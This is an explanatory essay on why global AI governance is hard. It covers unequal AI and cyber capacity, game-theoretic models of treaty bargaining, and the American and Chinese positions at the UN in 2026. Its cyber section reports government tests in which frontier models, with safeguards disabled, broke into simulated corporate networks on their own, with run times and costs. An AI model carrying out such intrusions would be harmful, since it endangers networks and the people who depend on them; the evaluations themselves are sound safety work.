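# Why global AI governance is hard: unequal capacity, bargaining over who gains, and package deals between states

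## Which states hold advanced AI and cyber capacity

Global AI governance consists of the treaties, standards, institutions and informal understandings through which states try to manage AI across borders. It is new and mostly voluntary. *The Differentiated Global South* (2026), by Cai and Guan of Fudan University in Shanghai, traces its recent growth at the United Nations. The General Assembly adopted a resolution linking AI to sustainable development in March 2024 and another on building countries' AI capacity that July. In August 2025 it voted to establish an independent scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but none of these steps requires states to limit what they build.

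The states involved in global AI governance have very unequal AI and cyber capacity. A *high-capacity state*, or leading state, has firms or agencies that can build *frontier models* (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) or mount advanced cyber operations. The United States and China are the clearest examples. A *low-capacity state* depends on others for advanced chips, frontier models and much of its cyber defence. *Middle powers* have some AI capacity, industrial strength or diplomatic influence, but no frontier developer that rivals those in the leading states.

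### Chips, data centres, developers, money and people

*Compute* means the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Analysts usually measure it in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American firm Nvidia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates a chip's H100-equivalent by dividing its peak number of operations per second by the H100's. This makes different chips comparable but ignores memory, and a fast chip with too little memory is idle much of the time while data is moved to it.

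Chip making is the most concentrated layer. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. China's main alternative is Huawei, which trails in both the performance of each chip and the number it can make. Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the two in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's total compute. Memory is a large part of Huawei's shortfall. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026. Epoch expects that gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, but it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to rise from nearly three times to nine over the same period.

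Comparing Nvidia with Huawei overstates the gap between the United States and China, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and China also uses chips from other companies. Estimates of the national gap are therefore smaller. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the American advantage at nine to one in October. In November the writer Dan Wang put it at about seven to one, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The difference between the two estimates probably means little, because nobody outside China has a full inventory. ChinaTalk also criticizes Washington for not collecting the customer records it would need to learn how Chinese firms use the compute they have.

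Satellite images offer one way around that secrecy. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest AI data centres in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, calculated how much heat the cooling units on and around its buildings could remove, and from that how much power the servers could draw. They used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips the servers contain. They estimate that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is roughly 7% of the compute at Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The figure is uncertain, but the gap is wide even at the top of its 90% interval, which runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

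The gap between the largest American and Chinese sites may grow. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* data sheet projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an increase of about three quarters. By Epoch AI's count, the record for the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and American firms have held it throughout.

A single site doesn't show a country's total capacity, and a map of sites leaves out the computing that its firms rent elsewhere. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that cites the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times Horinger's capacity. A map of sites also leaves out the supply of electricity, which data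 centres need to run. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a Chinese build-out of power generation that could help the country narrow its disadvantage.

Counts of data centres are much less useful. Cai and Guan quote two for the United States, over 5,400 from Stanford University's AI Index and 4,438 from the website Data Center Map. Data Center Map also lists about 500 each for Germany and the United Kingdom, 369 for China and 260 for the whole of Africa. The African figure does reflect a real scarcity, but China's place behind Germany shows that these counts do not measure AI capacity. They give a small server hall the same weight as Colossus 2.

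The gap between developers is smaller and is usually measured in months. Wang estimates that the leading American laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found a similar gap for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. On cyber tasks, two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that this result does not predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that closed models have made since. Measuring the lag in months also obscures how much can change in a single month, as AISI's cyber tests later in 2026 showed.

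The gap is widest in investment. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 and China's was $12.4 billion, according to the AI Index figures that Cai and Guan cite. This ratio of 23 to one is misleading because private investment excludes state funds and is a poor guide to what a company like Huawei spends out of its own revenue. Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of the Horinger campus alone at $6.4 billion so far, about half of the private investment figure for all of China in 2025.

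Skilled people are the hardest part of a state's AI capacity to count. Wang observes that high salaries and plentiful compute draw engineers to American laboratories from around the world, including many from China, so national tallies depend on whether they count researchers by where they grew up or where they now work. A tally of researchers would also omit the civil servants who can test a model or write a sound contract for one, and a shortage of those people may hurt a low-capacity state more than a shortage of AI scientists.

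### Cyber capacity

Cyber capacity needs to be measured separately from AI capacity because a state can have formidable hackers and almost no AI industry. North Korea is the usual example. The four parts of cyber capacity are finding security flaws, attacking, defending and recovering from attacks, and a state can be strong in some and weak in others.

Frontier models are now good at finding weaknesses in software that its maker has not yet fixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on real software and hardware in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top class. This skill can be used to repair software as well as to attack it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the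 head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the maintainers of Linux, the free operating system, patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Every country that runs Linux can use those patches, provided it has people to install them.

Attacking means turning a flaw into control of somebody else's network. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can do this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into unaided. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. They wanted to see whether a model could find its own way through a well-designed corporate network in which nobody had planted a route (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2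 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models solved this cyber range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in the 11 runs that finished, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

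The test conditions favoured the attacker. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore does not establish that a member of the public could do the same to a real company. The result still matters to governments because part of what once required a trained team is now a service that costs less than a night in a good hotel, and American firms control the version without safeguards. If open models remain some months behind, many more states and criminal groups will soon have something comparable.

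AI has so far helped less with defence, which means keeping intruders out or noticing them in time, than with attack. David Chismon, an NCSC official, warned in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A failed attack does the attacker little harm, whereas an automated defence that shuts down the wrong machine can halt a hospital. By late November the NCSC was seeing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access, and stressed that none of the weaknesses they exploited was new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Ordinary security work would stop much of this, but it requires staff.

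Recovering means restoring systems and data after a breach, which depends on clean backups, spare equipment and people who know the network. AISI's ranges do not measure this ability. Recovery is also the stage at which a poor state can suffer most from an attack that would do little harm to a rich one. Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the victim pays, disabled its finance ministry's systems for weeks.

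### Building AI, using it and governing it

The figures so far mostly concern who can build advanced AI. Using it is a separate capacity that takes electricity, internet connections, skills and data in local languages, though a state can buy or download the model itself. Governing it means being able to test models, set conditions for public purchases, and write and enforce rules. Cai and Guan similarly list regulatory capacity separately from infrastructure, research, capital and skills. They also warn against treating poorer countries as one bloc, since India and Fiji have little in common beyond their distance from the frontier.

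The placements below are rough judgements. Comparable figures on use are scarcer than figures on compute, so the middle column is the least certain.

| State | Building AI | Using AI | Governing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (leading) | Strongest, with most compute and the leading developers | Strong | Strong reach through its firms, export controls and testing standards |
| China (leading) | Second, with capable developers short of chips | Strong | Strong, with its own rules and a global governance initiative |
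| United Kingdom (middle power) | Moderate, with skilled people but no independent frontier developer | Strong | Strong, with a state institute that tests frontier models |
| India (middle power) | Limited at the frontier | Moderate, with a vast market and good public digital systems | Moderate, with real weight in multilateral forums |
| Kenya (low-capacity) | Weak | Uneven | Moderate on paper, with a data protection law and a national AI strategy |
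| Fiji (low-capacity) | Weak | Limited | Weak, with heavy reliance on outside templates for rules |

The United Kingdom can examine advanced AI models that it could not build. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but an American company owns it, and the models that AISI tested in November came from California. Kenya has a milder version of this mismatch, with laws and a strategy but few means of checking whether a foreign supplier's model does what the supplier promises. Such a state benefits more from having engineers to advise its delegation than from the right to sit in a negotiation.

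### The terms of a deal

This inequality affects negotiations because it shapes each state's *no-agreement outcome*, which is what the state gets if there is no deal. Without a treaty, the United States keeps its chips, its developers and its freedom to use both. Fiji still has only the access that foreign firms choose to sell it, and it remains exposed to attacks it cannot trace. The better a state's no-agreement outcome, the more it can demand for signing, and bargaining theory formalizes this relationship.

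A *side-payment* is money, technology or some other benefit that negotiators give to a state that would otherwise lose from an agreement. If a rule on chip security would leave Kenya worse off, other states might pay for the inspectors. A *package deal*, or issue linkage, joins several issues in one agreement so that a state's loss on one is offset by its gain on another. Kenya might accept the chip rule if the same treaty guaranteed its universities access to compute.

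The burden on each state depends on the kind of rule. A *restraint rule* limits what leading states may build or do with advanced AI or cyber tools, such as a ceiling on the compute in a single training run or a ban on AI-run attacks against power grids. Such rules constrain the leading states most, because few others could break them. An *anti-misuse rule* obliges every state to secure chips and models and to act against misuse on its own territory, for example by prosecuting a gang that runs an open model against foreign banks. This obligation is easier for the leading states to meet because they already have the police, laboratories and inspectors it requires, while a small state may have to create them. Some proposals contain both kinds of rule. A licensing scheme for advanced chips could cap what American firms assemble at home and also require customs officers in Mombasa to inspect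 shipments.

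## How unequal capacity changes an international bargain

Two governments can both want an AI treaty and still fail to sign one because they want different terms. Under a chip-security rule, for example, either Kenya or the United States could pay for the customs inspectors in Mombasa, and both governments might prefer either arrangement to no rule. Negotiation over how to divide the gains from an agreement is called *distributive bargaining*.

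### Choosing among agreements

Farrell (2024), in *How the Battle of the Sexes sheds light on the battle*, describes a simple model of this problem, the mixed-motive coordination game. Both players gain if they coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing so. Farrell recalls that the political scientist Jack Knight used such games to argue that power matters more to the origin of social rules than most economists think. The player who would do better without an agreement has the advantage.

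Stephen Krasner applied similar reasoning to states in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He argued that states negotiating over global communications mostly disagreed about which point to choose on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of agreements under which nobody can gain more unless somebody else gets less. Relative power, he argued, determined the choice. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the Earth from satellites), states disagreed on basic principles and power was very unequal, so they set no common rules and the stronger states did as they pleased. States did agree on rules for the radio spectrum and for telecommunications, where power was more even and everyone would have been worse off without coordination. The terms changed when new technologies changed who held power.

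These cases all come from one field, but they suggest a useful distinction for AI. A restraint rule resembles the remote-sensing case, since the United States can train a frontier model without Fiji's consent. An anti-misuse rule is closer to the radio-spectrum case, because even a leading state needs partners. American police, for example, cannot arrest a gang in another country without help from that country's government.

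Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every agreement faces problems of both distribution and cheating. States first have to choose among many possible deals, and then they have to keep one another to the one they chose. Fearon was replying to Krasner's critics and allies, who often argued over which problem was the main obstacle to cooperation. He defines the more powerful state on an issue as the one that loses less while there is no agreement.

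### Two rules and a package

Suppose a leading state, H, and a low-capacity state, L, are negotiating over two rules. The numbers are invented, and each is a gain or loss compared with no agreement.

| Agreement | H | L | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint rule alone | −1 | +4 | +3 |
| Anti-misuse rule alone | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| Both rules | +3 | +2 | +5 |

The restraint rule makes L safer but limits H's freedom to build. The anti-misuse rule protects H's firms and networks, but L has to pay for police and inspectors. So H refuses the first rule and L refuses the second, even though each would produce a net gain for the two states combined.

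A side-payment could make either rule acceptable to both states without a package deal. L could pay H between 1 and 4 to accept restraint, because a smaller payment would leave H with a loss and a larger one would exceed L's gain. H could pay L between 2 and 4 to accept the anti-misuse rule. These ranges are calculated as if a payment were worth as much to the state that receives it as to the one that makes it. They also don't account for how strange it would look for a poor country to pay a rich one to be careful.

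The package deal needs no money. H accepts restraint, losing 1 and giving L a gain of 4. In return, L accepts a duty, losing 2 and giving H a gain of 4. Tollison and Willett (1979) described this kind of exchange in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*. They observed that most of the well-known proposals to link issues came from countries trying to extend their dominance in one area into others, but showed that linkage could also work like ordinary trade and allow more agreements that benefit both sides.

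According to Sebenius's *Negotiation arithmetic*, adding issues can create or enlarge the range of deals that all parties would accept, but it can also shrink or destroy that range, or let a powerful party take a one-sided gain. Suppose H adds a third demand, that L stop taxing foreign AI firms, which is worth 1 to H and −3 to L. The package now gives H 4 and L −1, so L refuses it. If the demand were worth −1.5 to L, L would still sign, but would gain 0.5 instead of 2. Larger packages also take more work to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that the pioneers of linkage theory also stressed these transaction costs. Only evidence from past treaties can establish how often linkage is worth them.

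The package also depends on how much restraint costs H. If that cost is *c*, the package gives H 4 − *c* and L 2, for a joint gain of 6 − *c*. If *c* is below 4, both states gain and neither has to pay the other. If *c* is between 4 and 6, H would lose from the package unless L paid it. At *c* = 5, for example, H loses 1, so L could pay 1.5 and leave each state with a gain of 0.5. If *c* is 6 or more, there is no joint gain, so no payment can make both states better off.

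In practice *c* will change as the technology does. If the most capable models become much more valuable, or a rival looks likely to overtake H, then H gives up more by accepting restraint. *c* rises, and a bargain that once worked may fail. A serious accident could lower *c* by convincing H that it needs restraint for its own safety.

### Outside options

With *c* back at 1, the two states have a joint gain of 5 to divide. A standard benchmark in bargaining theory gives each state its no-agreement outcome plus half of what remains. Both get zero without an agreement, so each would receive 2.5. The package gives 3 to H and 2 to L, so H would pay L 0.5.

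Now suppose H has an outside option worth 2, perhaps a smaller chip-security pact with close allies. H will not accept less than 2 from a deal with L, which leaves 3 to share. Splitting the 3 equally gives H 3.5 and L 1.5, so L now pays H 0.5. The outside option raises H's share by 1 without H conceding anything more.

The same option makes agreement harder to reach. H now needs at least 2 from the package, so the deal works without a transfer only while *c* is below 2. The surplus disappears at *c* = 4 instead of *c* = 6. H will therefore refuse some costly restraint rules that it would have accepted if it had no alternative, whatever transfer L could offer.

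H's bargaining power depends partly on when it can collect the 2. If H collects it while talks continue, it can wait, and the split of 3.5 and 1.5 makes sense. If H must leave the talks for good to collect it, its threat to leave is less convincing, because staying would bring it 2.5. In some bargaining models, the split then stays equal. A leading state's existing chips and developers fit the first case, because the state keeps benefiting from them during the negotiation.

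An outside option can also hurt the state that lacks it. In *Ruling the World*, Gruber says states have "go-it-alone power" when they would benefit from an arrangement even if others stayed out. The others may then join because staying out has become worse than joining. Gruber's main cases are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, Gruber argues that the founders of the European monetary regime could take away everyone else's option of keeping the old status quo.

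In the example, suppose that H's pact with its allies also restricts chip sales to outsiders, so that L gets −3 instead of 0 if talks fail. H can then drop the restraint rule and offer only the anti-misuse rule. L will sign, because losing 2 is better than losing 3, and H gets 4 instead of the 3 it would have had from the package. L signs voluntarily but ends up worse off than before anyone proposed a treaty. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an AI agreement benefits all of them.

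In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance credits Gruber with explaining why states join institutions that balance-of-power thinking implies they should avoid. He disputes Gruber's explanation of why such institutions have multiplied and why states now form fewer alliances against the strongest power. Neither disagreement affects the arithmetic above, but whether H can change L's alternatives has to be established case by case. An export restriction has little effect if L can buy adequate chips or download a good enough model elsewhere.

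States that join reluctantly may later try to overturn the arrangement. Gruber suggests that this is partly why powerful founders leave terms loose. The European Monetary System, for example, allowed members to realign their exchange rates. Such flexibility gives the losers a way to soften the rules from inside. An AI treaty with a review clause could appeal to L for the same reason.

### Keeping the deal

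A *commitment problem* arises when a deal fails because one side expects the other to break its promise once paid. Suppose L buys the restraint rule with a single payment. H gets all the money on the first day, then loses 1 each year it keeps its promise. Unless something else punishes it, H will stop complying, however large the payment was. L can foresee this, so it will not pay.

Annual instalments are more promising. If L pays 2 each year, H can gain 1 a year by complying, or 2 once by taking an instalment and ignoring the rule. Which is worth more depends on H's *discount factor*, the weight it puts on a gain next year compared with the same gain now. H needs a discount factor of at least 1/2 to comply. L needs the same to keep paying, because it could enjoy one year of restraint worth 4 without paying, but would then lose an arrangement that brings it 2 a year.

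The package also needs enforcement. Suppose the two states repeat it every year, with *c* = 1. Either state can cheat by taking the other's concession and withholding its own, which gains the cheater 4 that year. The other state then ends the deal for good, and both get nothing afterward. If a state gains *g* a year from complying and its discount factor is *δ*, the deal is worth *g*/(1 − *δ*) to it, so it complies if *δ* is at least 1 − *g*/4. H gains 3 a year, so its discount factor must be at least 1/4, while L gains 2 a year and needs a discount factor of at least 1/2.

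If H loses 3.5 a year from restraint, the package still benefits both states, but H gains only 0.5 a year and will comply only if its discount factor is at least 0.875. That threshold is demanding because the discount factor reflects the chance that the deal will survive as well as the government's patience. Even a perfectly patient government would cheat if it expected a 15% chance each year that an election or a technical leap would end the deal anyway.

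Slow detection makes compliance harder still. Fearon's model includes a delay between a violation and the response to it. If each state in the example can cheat for two years before the other notices, they need considerably higher discount factors to comply.

| State and yearly gain | Other side responds after one year | Other side responds after two years |
|---|---|---|
| H, gaining 3 (*c* = 1) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
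| L, gaining 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| H, gaining 0.5 (*c* = 3.5) | 0.875 | 0.94 |

A hard bargain can also make the weaker state less likely to comply. If H uses its stronger position to extract 1 a year from L, L keeps only 1 and needs a discount factor of at least 0.75 to comply. Fearon finds more generally that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to break them. He adds that a weak state will tolerate such terms if a breakdown would hurt it enough. If L's no-agreement outcome were −3, as in the case of the chip restrictions, L would comply with a discount factor of only 0.43. Dependence can therefore sustain a lopsided agreement, at least until the weaker state finds another supplier.

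All these calculations assume that the threat to end the deal will be as strong next year as it is today. Suppose H expects to automate its defences within three years and will then no longer need L's police. After that, L could not hurt H by withdrawing its help. L has to pay for its new inspectors at the start, so it may refuse to begin. Dustin Tingley describes the general problem that a state expecting to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength. The more the other state cares about the future, the more reason it has to choose a wasteful alternative, including war. Treaties on advanced AI are difficult partly because relative strength can change so quickly.

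If governments expect no version of a deal to hold, they have little reason to bargain seriously. Fearon expects them to discuss monitoring, sign vague framework agreements or not negotiate at all. The United Nations resolutions on AI of 2024 and 2025 fit that description, but they could also reflect a lack of interest among the leading states. Cold War arms control is a clearer case. The Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory in the 1950s, and Fearon judges that the arms talks of that decade were not serious. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 was feasible because each side could easily detect the other's atmospheric tests. Satellite reconnaissance later made it possible to bargain over missiles in the talks that produced the SALT I agreements of 1972.

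### Why a long future can delay agreement

Patience makes a deal easier to keep, but Fearon finds that it can also make one harder to reach. He models the bargaining stage as a war of attrition. Two states prefer different versions of a deal, and each holds out, hoping the other will concede. Both suffer from the lack of an agreement while they wait.

He puts the possible deals on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *D* be the distance between the two versions, *k₁* and *k₂* each state's yearly cost of having no agreement, and *r* the rate at which both discount the future. A low *r* corresponds to a high discount factor. If neither state concedes at once, the average delay is

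*D* / (*r* × [1 + *k₁* + *k₂* − *D*]).

In Fearon's illustration, the two versions lie at opposite ends of the scale, each state's cost is 5, and *r* is 10%. The average delay is one year, and the states settle within the first year about 63% of the time. If *r* is 2% instead, the average delay rises to five years and the chance of settling in the first year falls to about 18%. A lower *r* means the states value the future more, so the better version is worth more to whichever state wins it, and each state loses less by conceding next year instead of today.

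Uncertainty about the other side's strength has a similar effect. In a second version of the model, each state knows its own loss from having no agreement but knows only that the other's is between 1 and 2. States with smaller losses hold out longer. At a discount rate of 10%, a state with a loss of 1.2 would wait about eleven years before conceding, and one with a loss of 1.8 about fourteen months. Waiting demonstrates strength because a state that suffers badly from delay would concede sooner. This suggests the longest standoffs should occur between states of roughly equal strength. When one side is plainly stronger, as the United States is compared with Fiji, the weaker side has less reason to hold out.

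Trade negotiations provide some support. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the decisive concessions just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. In the Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let several deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon also cites a 1955 memo in which the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output". He saw that as a reason to keep the arms race going and negotiate later on better terms. An American official who expects Huawei to remain far behind Nvidia could reason the same way about China.

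This result is less certain than the part of the theory about enforcement. Fearon allows the states only two possible deals, which he acknowledges is probably the model's most restrictive assumption. When states can propose any split and know each other's interests, standard models predict immediate agreement whatever the discount rate. When states have private information, some models predict long delays and others do not. Discount rates are also hard to measure, so Fearon offers his historical cases as a preliminary assessment.

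If he is right, H and L should find it easier to agree on a short AI treaty than a permanent one, because less depends on its terms. If the treaty expired after three years, they could also revise it as models improved. But a short treaty would weaken enforcement, since a state that expects the deal to end soon has less to lose by cheating.

### Relative gains

So far we have assumed that each state cares only about its own gain. Joseph Grieco argued in 1988, in a passage that Lieshout quotes, that states also compare their gains with those of their partners. Because a state's security depends on its relative capability, it will reject or leave even a deal that benefits it greatly if it believes its partners are gaining more.

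The package gives H 3 and L 2, so H leads by 1. Suppose that L subtracts *w* times H's lead from its own gain. L then values the deal at 2 − *w* and refuses if *w* is above 2, which means that it minds each unit of H's lead more than twice as much as it values each unit of its own gain. A payment of 0.5 from H to L would remove the lead.

Fearon makes a related criticism of Grieco. For relative gains to block a deal, a state must fear that its partner will later use its larger gains against it, which is a commitment problem. The states must also be unable to divide the benefits so as to preserve the current balance between them. Fearon finds little evidence of such fears in the trade disputes between the United States, Europe and Japan that supporters of the relative-gains theory studied. These governments bargained hard for the larger share, but mostly out of concern for their own economies.

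Duncan Snidal disagreed with Grieco, arguing that relative gains generally matter less as the number of states grows. One side's relative gain is the other's relative loss when there are only two states, but among many, two states that cooperate can both move ahead of those that do not. H also has little reason to fear that L will use its share of the gains to threaten it. That fear is more plausible between the United States and China, where each might turn a small lead into a military advantage.

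### More states, more interests

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* identifies competition between states and the differences among them as the two difficulties that international rules face and domestic rules do not. The example includes the differences but leaves out most of the competition. H might lose 1 from restraint if its rival accepts the same limits, but 5 if the rival refuses. The package would then work only if L paid H between 1 and 2. L cannot bring the rival in, so theorists also model a leader and a close rival directly.

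Having more low-capacity states creates other problems. Suppose ten of them would each gain 4 from H's restraint. A limit on what H builds protects them all whether or not they sign, so each would prefer the others to pay for it. Anti-misuse rules instead give small states leverage over H. If criminals can move to whichever country stays outside, H may need all ten to sign, and the last to do so can demand a large part of H's gain. States whose participation isn't needed are in a much weaker position. Fearon notes that the risk of exclusion works like impatience, because a state that holds out may find that the others have gone ahead without it. When talks with Britain over the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s, France and Germany repeatedly raised the prospect of forming their own free-trade area.

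H also contains groups with different interests. American firms own much of the compute and most of the models that a restraint rule would limit, so they would bear its cost. Banks, hospitals and the public would share the benefits of less misuse. Even if the government expects the country to gain 3 from the deal, a few companies may have good reason and ample money to oppose it.

The two states also would not know each other's payoffs. Suppose that restraint costs H either 1 or 5, and L cannot tell which but thinks there is a 60% chance that it is 1. L can make one final offer. If it offers the package with no payment, H accepts only when the cost is 1, so L gets 2 with a 60% chance, or 1.2 on average. If it adds a payment of 1, H accepts in either case, but L gets only 1. L therefore offers no payment, and the deal fails in the 40% of cases where restraint costs 5, even though it would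 still have produced a joint gain. H cannot solve this by saying its cost is high, because it would have the same reason to say so if the cost were low.

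## The view that leading states have little to gain from binding rules

Even if a leading state exaggerates how much it would lose through restraint, it may still lose a lot. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that the United States needs very little from other countries on AI governance. It might want their help with manufacturing, export controls, military bases or intelligence, but it does not want them to do more about AI itself, least of all regulate it.

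### What a leading state would give up

One argument for this view is that a leading state can restrict its own developers without a treaty. Most frontier developers are American, so if Washington came to think their models were too dangerous, it could restrict them under its own law. Chatham House, a think tank in London, concludes that the United States therefore has no incentive to bind its industry through a treaty. The Trump administration has already used this kind of power, stalling the release of Anthropic's Mythos model without any other country's consent, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme' as Amodei and Altman head*. A government can also reverse its own decision within days, whereas leaving a treaty takes time and angers the other members.

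Binding rules could also force leading states to reveal secrets. To check that a developer is obeying a limit, inspectors might need access to its training process or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Even a lighter system could require developers to disclose a model's size or the amount of compute used to train it. Leicht notes that earlier agreements on civilian technology mostly avoided sharing information that mattered to national security. He thinks AI is closer to disarmament, where enforcement has been notoriously difficult. Researchers have made verification more technically feasible, but he doubts that suspicious governments would trust it. Chatham House judges that China could not accept outside access to weights either.

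Treaties are also slow. Leicht points to the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation and nearly failed when AI became a major political issue during the negotiations. Heads of government then reopened compromises that their officials had already made. A treaty on AI-run cyberattacks would face the same difficulty. Models advanced so far on the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges during 2026 that a danger threshold negotiators chose in April would have been out of date before most parliaments could ratify it.

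The last concern is that a rival might sign and cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining in the 1970s. The United States had ended its own programme in 1969. A leading state that fears similar cheating on AI rules has to consider what it would lose by slowing down alone.

The bargaining model can combine these objections, which together are enough to prevent a deal even though none of them is enough alone. Suppose again that H loses 1 from restraint if its rival accepts the same limits and 5 if not, but H is now unsure what the rival will do. If H puts the probability that the rival will comply at *p*, it expects to lose 5 − 4*p*. The anti-misuse rule is worth 4 to H, so the whole package is worth 4*p* − 1, and H gains from it if *p* is above 1/4. If inspections would also reveal secrets worth 1,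 *p* must be above 1/2. If H could also get 2 from a pact with its allies instead, it would accept the package only if it were certain that the rival would comply.

The claim that a leading state can regulate AI at home is open to doubt. A government can block a release with legal power alone, but it needs expertise to judge whether a model is safe, and Chatham House finds that most regulators rely on what developers choose to show them. It cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will spend $527 billion on capital projects in 2026. By comparison, the British government committed £100 million over two years to its AI institute. American law also cannot make a Chinese developer withhold an open-weight model, and the best of these models are only months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Leicht is probably right that Washington does not want foreign governments to regulate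 American firms, but it would likely still gain something if China restrained its own.

Leicht thinks other countries can do little to change this calculation. Middle powers know less about AI than the governments they hope to constrain, and the leading states may see middle powers' proposals as attempts to catch up. Many middle powers also fear losing access to American chips and models. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* calls it a tragedy that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

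### The American position and the Security Council

American officials have consistently rejected international control of AI, though they usually give different reasons from the analysts. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a UN meeting that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to impose "centralized control and global governance", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, offered an alternative in June 2026 at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains. He urged governments to treat AI mainly as an opportunity and to pursue "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies. Pax Silica resembles H's pact with its allies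 in the model, because it gives the United States partners without requiring it to limit its own developers.

President Trump was blunter at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Roytburg reports that he called proposals for international oversight a "globalist scheme" and said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution". Gold (2026) observed in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping.

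The Security Council met on AI the next day. France, which held the presidency, had called the meeting, the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), an account of the week by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports France's argument that AI gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. On that reasoning, AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities should not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. He urged governments to write common rules through the UN and create a global governance mechanism, according to a Chinese-language report by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

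Kratsios replied that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He accepted that people were worried about controlling AI but did not think this justified a pause or a new global structure. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*, also quote his offer to allies and partners "to share in the benefits of this technology". He therefore offered access to American AI but refused limits on it.

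China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite position and wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of his speech, he criticized exclusive blocs that force countries to choose sides, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He called for more open-source technology and a larger role for developing countries, and promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body China had founded in Shanghai. He also called for action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and for human control over military decisions. The account mentions no limit on the models Chinese firms may build and no inspection of their data centres, so China's support for the UN is weak evidence that it would accept a restraint rule.

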